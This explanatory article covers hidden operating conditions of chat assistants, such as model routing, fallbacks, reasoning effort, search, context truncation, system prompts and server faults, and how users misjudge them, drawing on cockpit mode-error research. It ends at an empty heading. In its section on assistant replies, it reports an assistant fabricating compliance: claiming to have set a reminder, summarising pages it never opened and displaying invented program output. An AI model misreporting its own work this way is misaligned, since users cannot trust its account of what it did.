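# Hidden operating conditions and users' mental models of AI assistants

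## Modes, automation surprises and mental models

Assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, work under conditions that users often cannot see. Which model replied, whether the software searched the web first, and how much of a long document reached the model all affect how much users should trust the answer. An *operating condition* is any setting or state that changes what the assistant can do or how reliable its output is. People guess at these conditions, often without noticing, and then rely on answers they should have checked or discard answers they could have used. Psychologists and engineers studied this sort of misjudgement long before language models existed, first in text editors and later in aircraft cockpits, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

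### The Strasbourg crash

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 belonging to the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The aircraft had begun its descent at the correct point but came down far too fast. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, when about 800 would have kept the aircraft on the intended path.

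Pilots of the A320 could set the autopilot's descent as a slope in degrees (flight path angle mode) or as a rate in feet per minute (vertical speed mode). Both modes used the same knob and small window, and the window left off the last two zeros of the rate. According to *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of an A320 accident, a slope of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". Letters in the same window showed the mode, but the numerals were about three times as large. A little over four minutes before the descent, the captain had correctly converted the slope on the approach chart into degrees and announced it as 3.3. The commission that investigated the accident concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode when the descent began.

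The two meanings give very different descent rates. At 145 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,680 feet a minute. On a slope of 3.3 degrees it therefore descends at 14,680 × tan 3.3°, or about 850 feet a minute, which is close to the commission's "approximately 800" at normal approach speed. The Air Inter flight was going faster, at 180 to 192 knots, and in still air would have needed to descend at roughly 1,050 to 1,120 feet a minute to follow the same slope. Even using the higher figure, it was descending about three times as fast as the slope required.

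Retellings of the accident tend to state its cause with more certainty than the investigators did. In its chapter on the *Direct Causes of the Accident*, the commission wrote that it could not establish the reason for the descent rate "with any degree of certainty". The crew may have believed that the autopilot was in angle mode, because the captain either forgot to change the mode or pressed an identical button nearby that switches an altitude reading to metres. Or the captain may have known that he was in vertical speed mode and dialled 33 mechanically, because he had that number in mind from the briefing. The commission rated both accounts "quite probable" and did not rank one above the other. It considered an equipment fault very improbable but did not rule it out. The FAA page calls the mix-up of modes "highly probable", which is stronger than the commission's wording.

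Strictly speaking, only the mistaken belief about the mode is a mode error. For a designer, the distinction matters less than it might seem, because a window that shows two very different commands in nearly the same digits makes both mistakes more likely. "Three point three degrees" and "three thousand three hundred feet a minute" are hard to confuse when spoken aloud. A later version of the display shows the rate in full, as "-3300", which helps prevent either mistake. The Commission of Investigation thought the probability of confusing the two numbers was high, particularly for a crew new to the aircraft, but it could not demonstrate that the layout caused this crew's error.

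### Modes and mode errors

A *mode* is a state of a system in which an input produces a different result than it would in another state. For example, when caps lock is on, the same key types "A" instead of "a". A *mode error* is an action that would be right in the mode the user assumes but wrong in the mode the system is in.

The psychologist Donald Norman included mode errors in a general theory of human error. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defined a slip as the error that occurs when a person does something unintended, and sorted slips by the stage at which they arise: forming the intention, activating the learned routines that carry it out, or triggering those routines at the right moment. Norman placed mode errors in the first stage, although his *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983) describes a slip as a case where the intention was proper and the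 result did not match it. The two descriptions are consistent if one separates the goal from the particular act. The Strasbourg captain's goal, to descend at 3.3 degrees, was sound. On the mistaken-mode account, the act of dialling 33 suited a machine in a different state, and he carried it out exactly as he meant to, so more practice at turning the knob would not have helped.

Norman's view is that feedback would help. A later design handbook summarises the 1983 rules in its list of *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*: the system's state should be clearly available to the user, ideally in an unambiguous form. But the A320's state was available in a sense, because the letters were in the window.

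Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, made this difficulty part of the definition of a modal interface. In *The Humane Interface* (2000), Raskin called an interface modal with respect to a given gesture only when its response to the gesture depends on its current state and the user is not attending to that state at the time. Holding down Shift produces capitals just as caps lock does, but the finger on the key keeps the user aware of the state, so the error that caps lock causes rarely happens. By Raskin's definition, modality depends on the user's attention as well as on the device. The same panel can be modal for a busy pilot but not for an idle one, and this can change from one moment to the next.

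This fits the last minutes at Strasbourg fairly well. The controller's guidance had brought the aircraft round too tightly, and both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. Nearly everything they said to each other was about the horizontal path. Designers therefore need to check not only that the screen displays the state, but also that someone whose attention is elsewhere will notice it.

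Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots and cockpit automation at Ohio State University, pointed out in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same action means different things in different modes. Calling the result "human error" leaves out the machine's design.

### Automation that changes mode by itself

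Early work on mode errors dealt mostly with devices like word processors. Such a device stays in one mode until somebody presses something, and an unnoticed mode does no harm until the user acts. Sarter and Woods argued that this picture was too narrow for newer cockpits. Their main case was the Flight Management System, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route from takeoff to landing. It changes mode when the pilot tells it to, but also when the aircraft reaches a target programmed earlier, and when its protective logic acts to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration. The pilot then has to keep track of a mode that nobody has just selected. Sarter and Woods called the ability to do this *mode awareness*, and they included in it anticipating what the automation will do next.

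Sarter and Woods's most instructive example is the crash of an Indian A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had entered a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle, the nose pitches up or down to hold the chosen speed, and the autopilot disregards any altitude limits in its program. A pilot could enter this mode deliberately by choosing a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. Pulling the speed knob also worked if the aircraft was in a certain other mode. Choosing a lower altitude was enough by itself if the aircraft had already come within about 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Sarter and Woods attribute the accident in part to this last route. They think the pilot did not know the aircraft had come so close to the old target, and so did not expect a mode change and had no particular reason to look for one. The crew found out ten seconds before impact, too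 late to recover with the engines at idle.

Here the pilot did act, but when a machine can run long sequences unattended, the user can also go wrong by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods call this failure to step in an error of omission, as opposed to the errors of commission that people make with text editors. It is harder to catch because an unwanted mode may have no visible effect for a long time. The problem is worse when the indications of mode are scattered over several displays, or when a second person changes the state without the first one knowing.

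Sarter and Woods drew on incident reports from airline pilots, observations of pilots in training, and a simulator experiment with twenty pilots. They traced the difficulties to what they called "buggy" mental models and to displays that do not clearly show what the automation is doing. They attributed both problems to design. Designers had not anticipated how much people would need to know to use their machines, and had left pilots to work out the state of the automation from raw indications at the busiest moments of a flight.

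### Automation surprises and mental models

An *automation surprise* occurs when an automated system does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user did expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, collected the questions that pilots ask at such moments, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" The surprise starts with a mismatch between what the user thinks the machine is going to do and what it is actually going to do, which can go unnoticed for some time. Crews seldom discover the mismatch from the displays. They usually notice it when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started down, and by then there may be little time left. Woods and Sarter judged the danger greatest when the machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction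 while the user's mental model has gaps and feedback is weak.

A mode error is an action and an automation surprise is an experience, so either can occur without the other. An automatic change of mode can startle a user who has made no error. Strasbourg seems to be the reverse case, in which the crew misunderstood what the aircraft was doing but were never surprised by it. During the descent, which lasted about a minute, the vertical speed indicator reached the end of its scale and turned amber. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain noticed that the airspeed was too high and extended the airbrakes to reduce it, but nothing on the recordings suggests that he asked why the aircraft was speeding up. The Commission of Investigation remarked that people's mental images of a situation can be "spectacularly resistant to discordant signals".

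A *mental model*, the broader term in this literature, is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, used to predict what it will do. It can cover how to use the system, how the system works, or both. Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that pilots had more to learn about both with each generation of automation, but that the pressing need was to learn how to operate it in varying situations.

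The A320 illustrates the difference. Its mode button switched two settings together, pairing steering by compass heading with vertical speed, and steering by track over the ground with flight path angle. A pilot who knows how to use the panel knows to press the button, dial the angle and pull the knob. Knowing how the panel works as well lets the pilot reason that "I am steering by heading, so this number is a rate", and catch a missed step. In one variant of the mistaken-mode account, the captain forgot this pairing or was wrong about it.

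Sarter and Woods warned, however, that people can recite how a system works and still fail to apply that knowledge when they need it. They called this inert knowledge. A mental model has to yield the right prediction in the situation at hand, and asking people to explain a system will not always reveal whether theirs does. Good models also take time to form. The Commission of Investigation cites an estimate that pilots need some 800 hours on a new-generation aircraft before they have a clear idea of the extent and limits of what they know about it. The captain at Strasbourg had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot about 60. Both had taken a conversion course, whereas most people who use a chat assistant have taken no course on it.

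### The parts of an assistant

An AI *assistant* is the whole product that a person uses. Its answers come from a *model*, a language model trained to take in text and generate more text, which the company running the product surrounds with other software. Before the user's first message arrives, the model has usually received instructions from the developer (the *system prompt*), which shape its manner and limits and which the user does not normally see. The model may have tools, such as a web search, a program for running code or a reader for uploaded files. Some assistants also have a memory, which consists of notes from earlier conversations that the software inserts into later ones. One product may use several models of different ability, with a *router*, software that selects which model answers each message. Everything the model works from at a given moment, including instructions,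 notes and documents, has to fit into its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. An assistant that carries out actions over many steps, such as editing files or sending email, is an *agent*.

Some of these operating conditions are modes in the sense above. The same question can return this morning's news with web search on, or year-old information from training data with it off. When a router picks the model, the system is also in a state that the user did not select. Other conditions vary by degree, such as how much of a document reaches the model. Suppose someone uploads a long contract and asks whether any clause allows early termination, and the assistant answers no. If the model received the whole contract, that answer is decent evidence that there is no such clause. If the software passed on only the first half, the answer covers only that half.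 Like the digits 33, the "no" can mean two things, but here the ambiguity is in the machine's output. A pilot's misread number makes the aircraft behave visibly oddly, whereas a wrong "no" looks the same as a right one, so the user may discover the error weeks later or never.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The Strasbourg Commission of Investigation also observed that pilots need some confidence in an aircraft to fly it, because confidence lets them look away between checks. Pilots with too much confidence check too rarely and miss what is happening, while those with too little check so often that they run out of attention. A pilot can also trust some parts of an aircraft more than others. The captain was wary of the A320 in general and had put off converting to it for as long as he could, but the commission thought he probably had almost total confidence that the autopilot would do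 what he asked, or what he thought he had asked. A single rating of his "trust in the aircraft" would have been low and would have missed what mattered, his confidence in the autopilot.

For assistants, it is more useful to look at whether users accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Well-placed reliance | Under-reliance |
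| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Well-placed doubt |

*Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong output, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a correct one. Together they make up *misplaced reliance*. The table also shows the difference between how readily a user accepts answers in general and how well the user tells right answers from wrong ones, which is called *discrimination*.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A user who accepts them all makes 20 errors, all from over-reliance. If a stern warning makes this user reject every other answer regardless of content, over-reliance falls to about 10 cases, but the user also rejects about 40 right answers. Total errors rise to about 50, even though a measure of over-reliance alone would show an improvement. Discrimination can be measured as the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.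 This user scores zero before the warning and about zero after it. A user who accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and only 4 of the 20 wrong ones makes 8 errors and scores 75 percentage points (95 minus 20).

A *cue* is anything in the interface that tells the user about the system's state or the reliability of its output, such as a label, a warning, a colour or a sentence in the answer itself. A cue that only makes people more suspicious leads them to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. People who design or evaluate an assistant therefore need to know which of its operating conditions users get wrong, and which cues, if any, help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

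## Listing the conditions an assistant's answer depends on

Providers document most of the conditions that shape an assistant's answers, but they scatter the details across help pages, developer manuals, release notes and incident reports. Anyone who wants to find out which conditions users misjudge first has to compile a list for each product.

### How to draw up the list

The easiest way to list these conditions is to follow a single message from the moment the user sends it, noting at each step anything that could have gone differently even if the user had typed the same words. In a typical assistant, the software first picks a model and a level of reasoning effort. It then assembles the model's input: the system prompt, notes from earlier chats, the conversation so far and passages from any files. The model generates its answer on the provider's servers, sometimes stopping to search the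 web or run a program. A safety check may interrupt and pass the request to another model.

Each entry should then note how the answer would differ, who or what can make the change, and what the user sees of it. Changes can come from the user, the provider, an administrator in a workplace, an automatic process such as a usage limit, or text that the assistant reads. The last of these has no counterpart in the A320, whose autopilot could not change mode because of something printed on the approach chart.

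Documentation provides a first draft of the list, which testing then corrects. To test a condition, the tester asks the same questions under each setting and repeats them several times, because a model's output varies from run to run even when nothing has changed. An outsider can vary the model, the effort level, search and memory, but usually only the provider can vary the system prompt or the servers.

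Each entry also needs a date. The model behind ChatGPT's "Instant" menu option, for example, can change as newer models arrive, according to *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, OpenAI's help page for organisations. Changing one setting can also change others, so the tester should check what else changes. In mid-2026, according to OpenAI, memory and connected apps were unavailable with the GPT-5.5 Pro model in ChatGPT.

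### The model and its reasoning effort

The name on the menu does not always identify the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a user who selects GPT-6 gets GPT-6 Sol at every thinking level except Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, but the menu option does not include the word "Sol". People on the free plan can press "Think" for harder questions, but this runs GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model of an older family. Usage limits can also change the model. When subscribers on the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 at medium effort.

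Claude, Anthropic's assistant, shows the selected model and effort level next to the send button, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. When a safety check flags a request, Claude may rerun it on a less capable model, a switch known as a *fallback*. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, search results and files, so an uploaded document can trigger a switch even when the user's own words would not. Claude displays a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

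Reasoning effort controls how much text a model generates for a request, including reasoning that the user may never read. Anthropic explains in *Effort*, a page for developers, that lower effort also means fewer and terser tool calls. It warns that with long agent prompts, the small model Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort. On Claude Fable 5.2, effort barely changes the length of a reply. Length is therefore a poor guide to effort, and a hasty answer can look much like a careful one.

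The same effort level can also mean different things on different models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 both offer "high", but Anthropic calibrated their levels differently, so the amount of thinking differs. Defaults vary too. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a developer who upgrades without specifying a level gets one level lower than before. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, ChatGPT may add reasoning automatically while "Instant" remains selected.

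Displaying the level may not be enough to make people act on it. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming agent, from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the screen seemed frozen. It explained the change in a message in the product. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company added notices at startup and made the effort selector more prominent, but most people stayed on medium, and in April Anthropic raised the default. Some of those users may have been content with medium, while others may never have connected the setting with the answers they were getting.

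### Search, code execution and the training cutoff

Without a search, a model answers from training data that stop at a certain date, its *cutoff*. Users can often ask for a search, and administrators can disable the feature, but ordinarily the model chooses when to search. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) lists better choices about when to search as one of that model's improvements. Two similar questions in a row may therefore produce one answer from today's web and one from training data. The answer that used the web usually includes links, but people easily overlook their absence from the other.

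Calculations similarly depend on whether the assistant runs code. When a user asks for the average of a column of 2,000 figures, the assistant can write and run a short program, or the model can generate a plausible number directly. The number looks equally precise in both cases.

The cutoff depends on the model. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 for Haiku 4.5, August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6 and January 2026 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic gives May 2026 for Opus 5, and its *Models overview* gives June 2026 for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts that model's cutoff at 30 April 2026. Switching models can therefore change the cutoff, and a fallback from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 moves it back four months. The menus show only the model's name, so users have to look these dates up. Even the published date may overstate how current a model's knowledge is, because Anthropic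 distinguishes the end of a model's training data from the date up to which its knowledge is reliable. The two dates presumably differ because people keep writing about an event for months after it happens.

### The text that reached the model

Providers measure a context window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A large window can hold about a million tokens, or several long books. The limit depends on the product as well as the model. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a window of a million tokens for developers, but Anthropic lists 500,000 for the same model in the Claude app. Input also can't fill the whole window. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, but OpenAI allows at most 922,000 for input, which leaves 128,000 for output.

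When a conversation in the Claude app nears the limit, the software replaces the earlier messages with a summary. This works only on paid plans and only if the user has switched on code execution, which few people would guess from the setting's name. Anthropic says that Claude can still consult the full history and that the user may notice Claude "organizing its thoughts". The screen still shows every message in full, so a user can scroll up and read an exact figure that the summary has condensed or left out. OpenAI has acknowledged that each such summary in Codex, its programming agent, can also leave out details, in a passage quoted by the technology news site 9to5Mac at the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

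Claude lets users collect documents in a "project". According to Anthropic, when the documents in a project on a paid plan approach the context window's limit, Claude automatically switches to a retrieval mode. The model then no longer receives the whole collection, but uses a search tool to find passages that seem relevant and works from those. An earlier help page from Anthropic told users that this "feels similar" to working with an ordinary project. But a search that misses the termination clause in a long contract also leads the model to answer wrongly that there is none. Fitting the whole contract into the window removes that risk, though Anthropic's *Context windows* cautions developers that more context "isn't automatically better".

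ChatGPT's memory can draw on saved notes, past chats, files and a connected Gmail account when the model determines that they would improve a reply. On the free plan, it draws on fewer past chats. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has displayed "memory sources", which let the user see, correct or delete what went into a personalised answer. OpenAI warns that this list may be incomplete. For example, it might show the most relevant past chats but omit others that the assistant also searched and used. An odd assumption in a reply could therefore come from an old note even if the user finds nothing wrong in the list.

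The system prompt is harder still to inspect. Either the provider or a company that has built a product on the provider's model may write it. In January 2026, OpenAI changed the prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and announced this in its release notes. A change meant only to alter style can also affect accuracy. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that included "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". It had tested the wording for several weeks without seeing any harm. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

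No individual user could have spotted a drop of that size from the answers alone. If accuracy fell from 90% to 87%, a tester would need to ask about 1,800 questions under each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Asking both versions the same questions can reduce that number, but it would still be far more than anyone would ask in a day's work.

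Even with the same text and settings, the answer depends on *numerical precision*, which is how finely the servers round numbers. A model produces each word through an enormous number of calculations, and the servers have to round the results. Coarser rounding saves memory and time, usually with little loss of quality. Occasionally it changes which word comes next, and that word affects the rest of the answer. Users of a chat assistant cannot choose the precision.

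The completed list for ChatGPT and Claude in late 2026 looks roughly like this.

| Condition | What changes in the answer | Who or what can change it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Ability, style, cutoff, size of context window | User; provider; usage limits; safety checks, including checks on text the assistant reads | Claude shows the model's name and labels fallback answers; one ChatGPT menu name can cover several models |
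| Reasoning effort | Depth of reasoning, number of searches and checks | User; provider, through the default; automatic reasoning in ChatGPT | Selected level; ChatGPT may add reasoning while "Instant" stays selected |
| Web search and code execution | Current or old facts; calculated or merely plausible figures | User; administrator; the model, message by message | Usually links after a search; no special mark on an answer written without tools |
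| Training cutoff | The latest facts available without a search | Provider; anything that switches the model | A date in the documentation |
| Share of a long file or chat read | Whether "it isn't in there" covers the whole text | User, through the amount of text; provider; automatic summaries and retrieval | Sometimes a brief message in Claude during summarising; retrieval feels like ordinary use |
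| Memory of earlier chats | Personal details and assumptions | User; provider; the model, which selects what to use | A list of sources in ChatGPT, possibly incomplete |
| System prompt | Tone, length, sometimes accuracy | Provider, or the company that built the product | Normally nothing; release notes announce some changes |
| Numerical precision | Occasional wrong or odd words | Provider; faults in servers and their software | Nothing |

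### One question under four conditions

Suppose a programmer asks in early December 2026 which version of a software library is current, and the assistant replies, "The current stable version is 4.2." If the assistant has just searched the web and opened the library's release page, its reply is good evidence of the current version. The assistant might have found an old tutorial instead, but the programmer can check the link in a few seconds.

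If Claude Opus 5.5 gives the same reply without searching, it relies on training data that end in June. At best, the programmer learns which version was current about five months ago. How much this matters depends on the library. If new versions come out at random, on average once every three months, the chance that none has appeared in five months is e^(−5/3), or about 19%. For a library that averages one new version every two years, the chance is about 81%, and the programmer might reasonably use the answer without checking it.

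Suppose the programmer had asked earlier in the conversation for help with a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. Such requests can cause a fallback from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic notes that the menu then stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation. Opus 4.8's training data end in January, about ten months ago, so for the library with a new version every three months, the chance that 4.2 is still current drops to about 4%. Claude has displayed the change of model correctly, but the label helps only if the programmer knows that Opus 4.8 has an earlier cutoff and remembers this while asking a question unrelated to security.

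The reply could also come from the library's own change log, which the programmer has uploaded to a large project in retrieval mode. The search tool finds a passage announcing version 4.2, but the model never receives the later passage announcing 5.0. The answer shows only that 4.2 was the newest version in the passages the tool found, which could be years old, though it may look like the best supported of the four because it comes from the developers' own file. A standing warning that "the assistant may be out of date" would appear under all four replies, including the one from the web search, where it is least needed.

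### Conditions the provider has not measured

Sometimes nobody at the provider knows the state of a condition. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse, and the company took weeks to find the causes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives a fairly full account.

On 5 August, the software began misrouting some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a longer context window it had not yet released. At first, this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers greatly increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests was lower on other companies' cloud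 services, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The harm was uneven in a way these percentages do not show. Once a message had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages were likely to go there too. One person could get poor answers for a whole conversation while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing, so comparing notes would only have confused them.

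The other two faults began in late August. One was a configuration error on some servers that occasionally gave a high probability to words or symbols that rarely belong in the context. The symptoms were visible, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious errors in code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

The remaining fault involved numerical precision. To produce a word, Claude calculates a probability for each candidate, discards the unlikely ones and picks from the rest at random. The model calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the software that translated its code for the chips carried out some steps with 32-bit numbers. Steps that should have identified the same word as most probable could then produce different results, and the most probable word was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic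 had patched one form of the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the patch, believing it had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper flaw in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not report what share of requests had this fault or the stray characters.

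Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic. In its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), the company credited users' detailed reports with helping it isolate the faults.

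A better label would not have helped the people whose messages went to the wrong servers, because the name "Sonnet 4" on their screens was accurate. The list should therefore record what the provider knows about each condition. The provider's software sets or can record the model, the effort level, any searches, the cutoff and the passages retrieved from a file, so the provider could display all of them. It knows the wording of a system prompt but may not have measured the effect, as with the instruction about 25 words. It cannot display a fault like those of 2025 while it does not know the fault exists. An entry for numerical precision should say "not measured" unless someone has recently tested the servers that users reach, because "normal" would be an unsupported claim.

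More testing narrows this gap without closing it. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, but on 26 March 2026 it released a change to Claude Code that contained an error. The software was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it kept clearing it at every turn, so Claude worked with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users saw Claude become forgetful and repetitive but could not see the cause. The error got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

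One of them, Stella Laurenzo, tried to measure the decline from outside. Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account did not confirm every claim in the audit, but InfoQ judged that the symptoms closely matched the causes the company had identified. Someone who asks a chat assistant a few questions a day has no such large record to compare, and can hardly tell a fault from an ordinary bad answer.

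## Finding out what users believe about those conditions

Users seldom state what they believe about an assistant, so researchers have to infer it from what users type, say or predict. Chat logs are a good place to start if the researchers know exactly what the assistant could do. For example, a request to read a web page suggests a mistaken belief only if the assistant could not browse.

### Requests for abilities the assistant lacked

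*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) used WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, recorded from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot's public source code shows that it sent the model only the conversation so far and a few settings for generating text. It handled only text and had no web browsing, file uploads or tools for running code. Users could not create accounts, so it remembered nothing from earlier conversations. These conditions were the same for every user on every day. In a commercial product they can change with the subscription, the date or the message, so an outsider reading the log often cannot tell whether a request was a mistake.

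The researchers started with the 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. Language models flagged possible cases, and at least one researcher read each flagged conversation. After they removed duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, 754 remained. In 450 of these, the user asked for something that presupposed an ability the assistant lacked.

| What the user presupposed | Typical request | Conversations |
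|---|---|---|
| The assistant can open web pages | Read the documentation at this link | 221 |
| It calculates as a calculator does | Work out this integral | 85 |
| It can run code | Run this program and test it | 84 |
| It can produce images, plots or sound | Draw this function | 62 |
| It remembers earlier conversations | Carry on with yesterday's code | 8 |
| It can reach the user's own computer | Copy this to my clipboard | 7 |
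| It knows what came out after its training | Update this to the latest version | 6 |
| A typed command resets the conversation | "clear" | 5 |

The counts add up to more than 450 because some conversations fit two descriptions. The 754 conversations were already suspected of showing a mistaken belief, so the counts don't mean that 60% of users were mistaken. The 450 are about 4% of all the Python conversations, and that is a minimum because the models may have missed cases. The small numbers at the bottom of the table need particular care. Users asked outright for something newer than the training data in only six conversations, but someone who asks an ordinary question about a software library and trusts a year-old answer leaves no trace of the mistake.

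A user may also just be experimenting. Someone who asks a chatbot for 9 + 10 probably knows the answer and wants to see what happens. Others may have pasted in a whole homework assignment, including an instruction to attach a screenshot, without considering what the assistant could do. O'Brien and colleagues marked 79 of the 450 conversations as possible coursework, and describe all 450 as *potential* misconceptions. Occasionally the user's next message makes clear what they believed. One user asked for a picture of a function, received Python code for drawing it, and objected that the assistant should draw the plot directly in the chat window.

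Many current assistants can browse and run code, so several of these requests would now be reasonable. Users can still make the mistake when an administrator has disabled a feature or a company has built a product with fewer features on the same model.

### How the assistant replied

The most informative reply was a refusal that named the missing ability. O'Brien and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and found an explicit refusal in 138 of the 450 conversations, or 31%. The rate was 63% for images and other non-text output, 36% for running code, 26% for calculations and 25% for web pages. The rates differ partly because, for images, code and calculations, the researchers excluded conversations in which the user seemed happy to receive a program instead, which raised the share of refusals in those categories.

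Other replies gave the user less information. Sometimes the assistant complied but warned, for example, that a web scraper might need adapting to the page's actual layout. Sometimes it did a different task, such as writing a script when the user wanted a number. It also answered many arithmetic and short coding questions without mentioning that it had not run any code.

In the most extreme cases, the assistant fabricated compliance. It claimed to have set a reminder for a phone call, and it summarised web pages it had never opened. One user supplied eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The assistant wrote a suitable program and displayed its supposed output, which was two combinations of numbers. Both add up to 389, so a user who checked only the addition would have found nothing wrong, but one includes a 6 and the other a 14, and neither number was on the user's list.

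### Expectations from older software

People apply what they have learned from other software to an assistant. Michelle Brachman and colleagues studied users of an assistant that used tools to look up information. According to a summary by O'Brien and colleagues, users commonly expected it to follow fixed rules, like a decision tree or a database lookup, and assumed that its answers came from a search rather than from training data. The sample was narrow, with 24 participants from one large technology company, according to *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a blog post about the study.

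Experience with chatbots does not necessarily correct such ideas. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people and had them think aloud while they did four searches. All had regularly used chatbots for searching over the previous year, and they rated their technical knowledge at about 8 out of 10 on average. Yet most had ideas too abstract to explain why a particular search had turned out as it did. A participant could picture the assistant's source as both a mass of loose text and an orderly database. The difference matters when an assistant reports that it found nothing. An empty result from a complete database is good evidence that the item does not exist, but a model's failure to produce a fact from its training data is very weak evidence.

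Old habits can also mislead people about what an assistant can access. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. That list tells the version-control program Git which files to leave out of its records, often including files that contain passwords. An agent may read those files anyway and send their contents to the company that runs the model.

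Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* that expectations from human teamwork also mislead people. Their paper is theoretical, and there is some evidence that people do not simply treat an assistant as a colleague. In the interviews for *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), participants left much open when they described a project for a human colleague but wrote rigid, prescriptive instructions for an AI.

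### Products that look alike

An expectation can be right for one product and wrong for another that looks similar. In July 2023, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an optional tool that let GPT-4 run Python, and it later made the tool a default feature. The WildChat chatbot also offered GPT-4 behind a text box but never had the tool. Someone who moved from one to the other could reasonably have expected both to run a program. O'Brien and colleagues treat this variation between products as a separate difficulty from understanding language models. Because their logs are anonymous, they cannot tell where any particular user picked up an expectation.

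In *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 21 people's ideas about ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Participants went through the steps of booking a hotel with each, then drew where their personal details had gone. Gemini used Google's own hotel search, while ChatGPT used a plug-in from the travel company Expedia. Participants had a simpler and more consistent picture of the ChatGPT setup, and they trusted it more, even though people generally trust a company's own services more than an outsider's.

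The ChatGPT booking involved an extra company, so a simple mental model was not necessarily accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher trust to this simplicity. However, some participants saw a chatbot as representing its parent company, and their existing opinions of Google may also have affected their answers. With 21 interviews, it is hard to separate the two effects.

### Replies that confirm a false assumption

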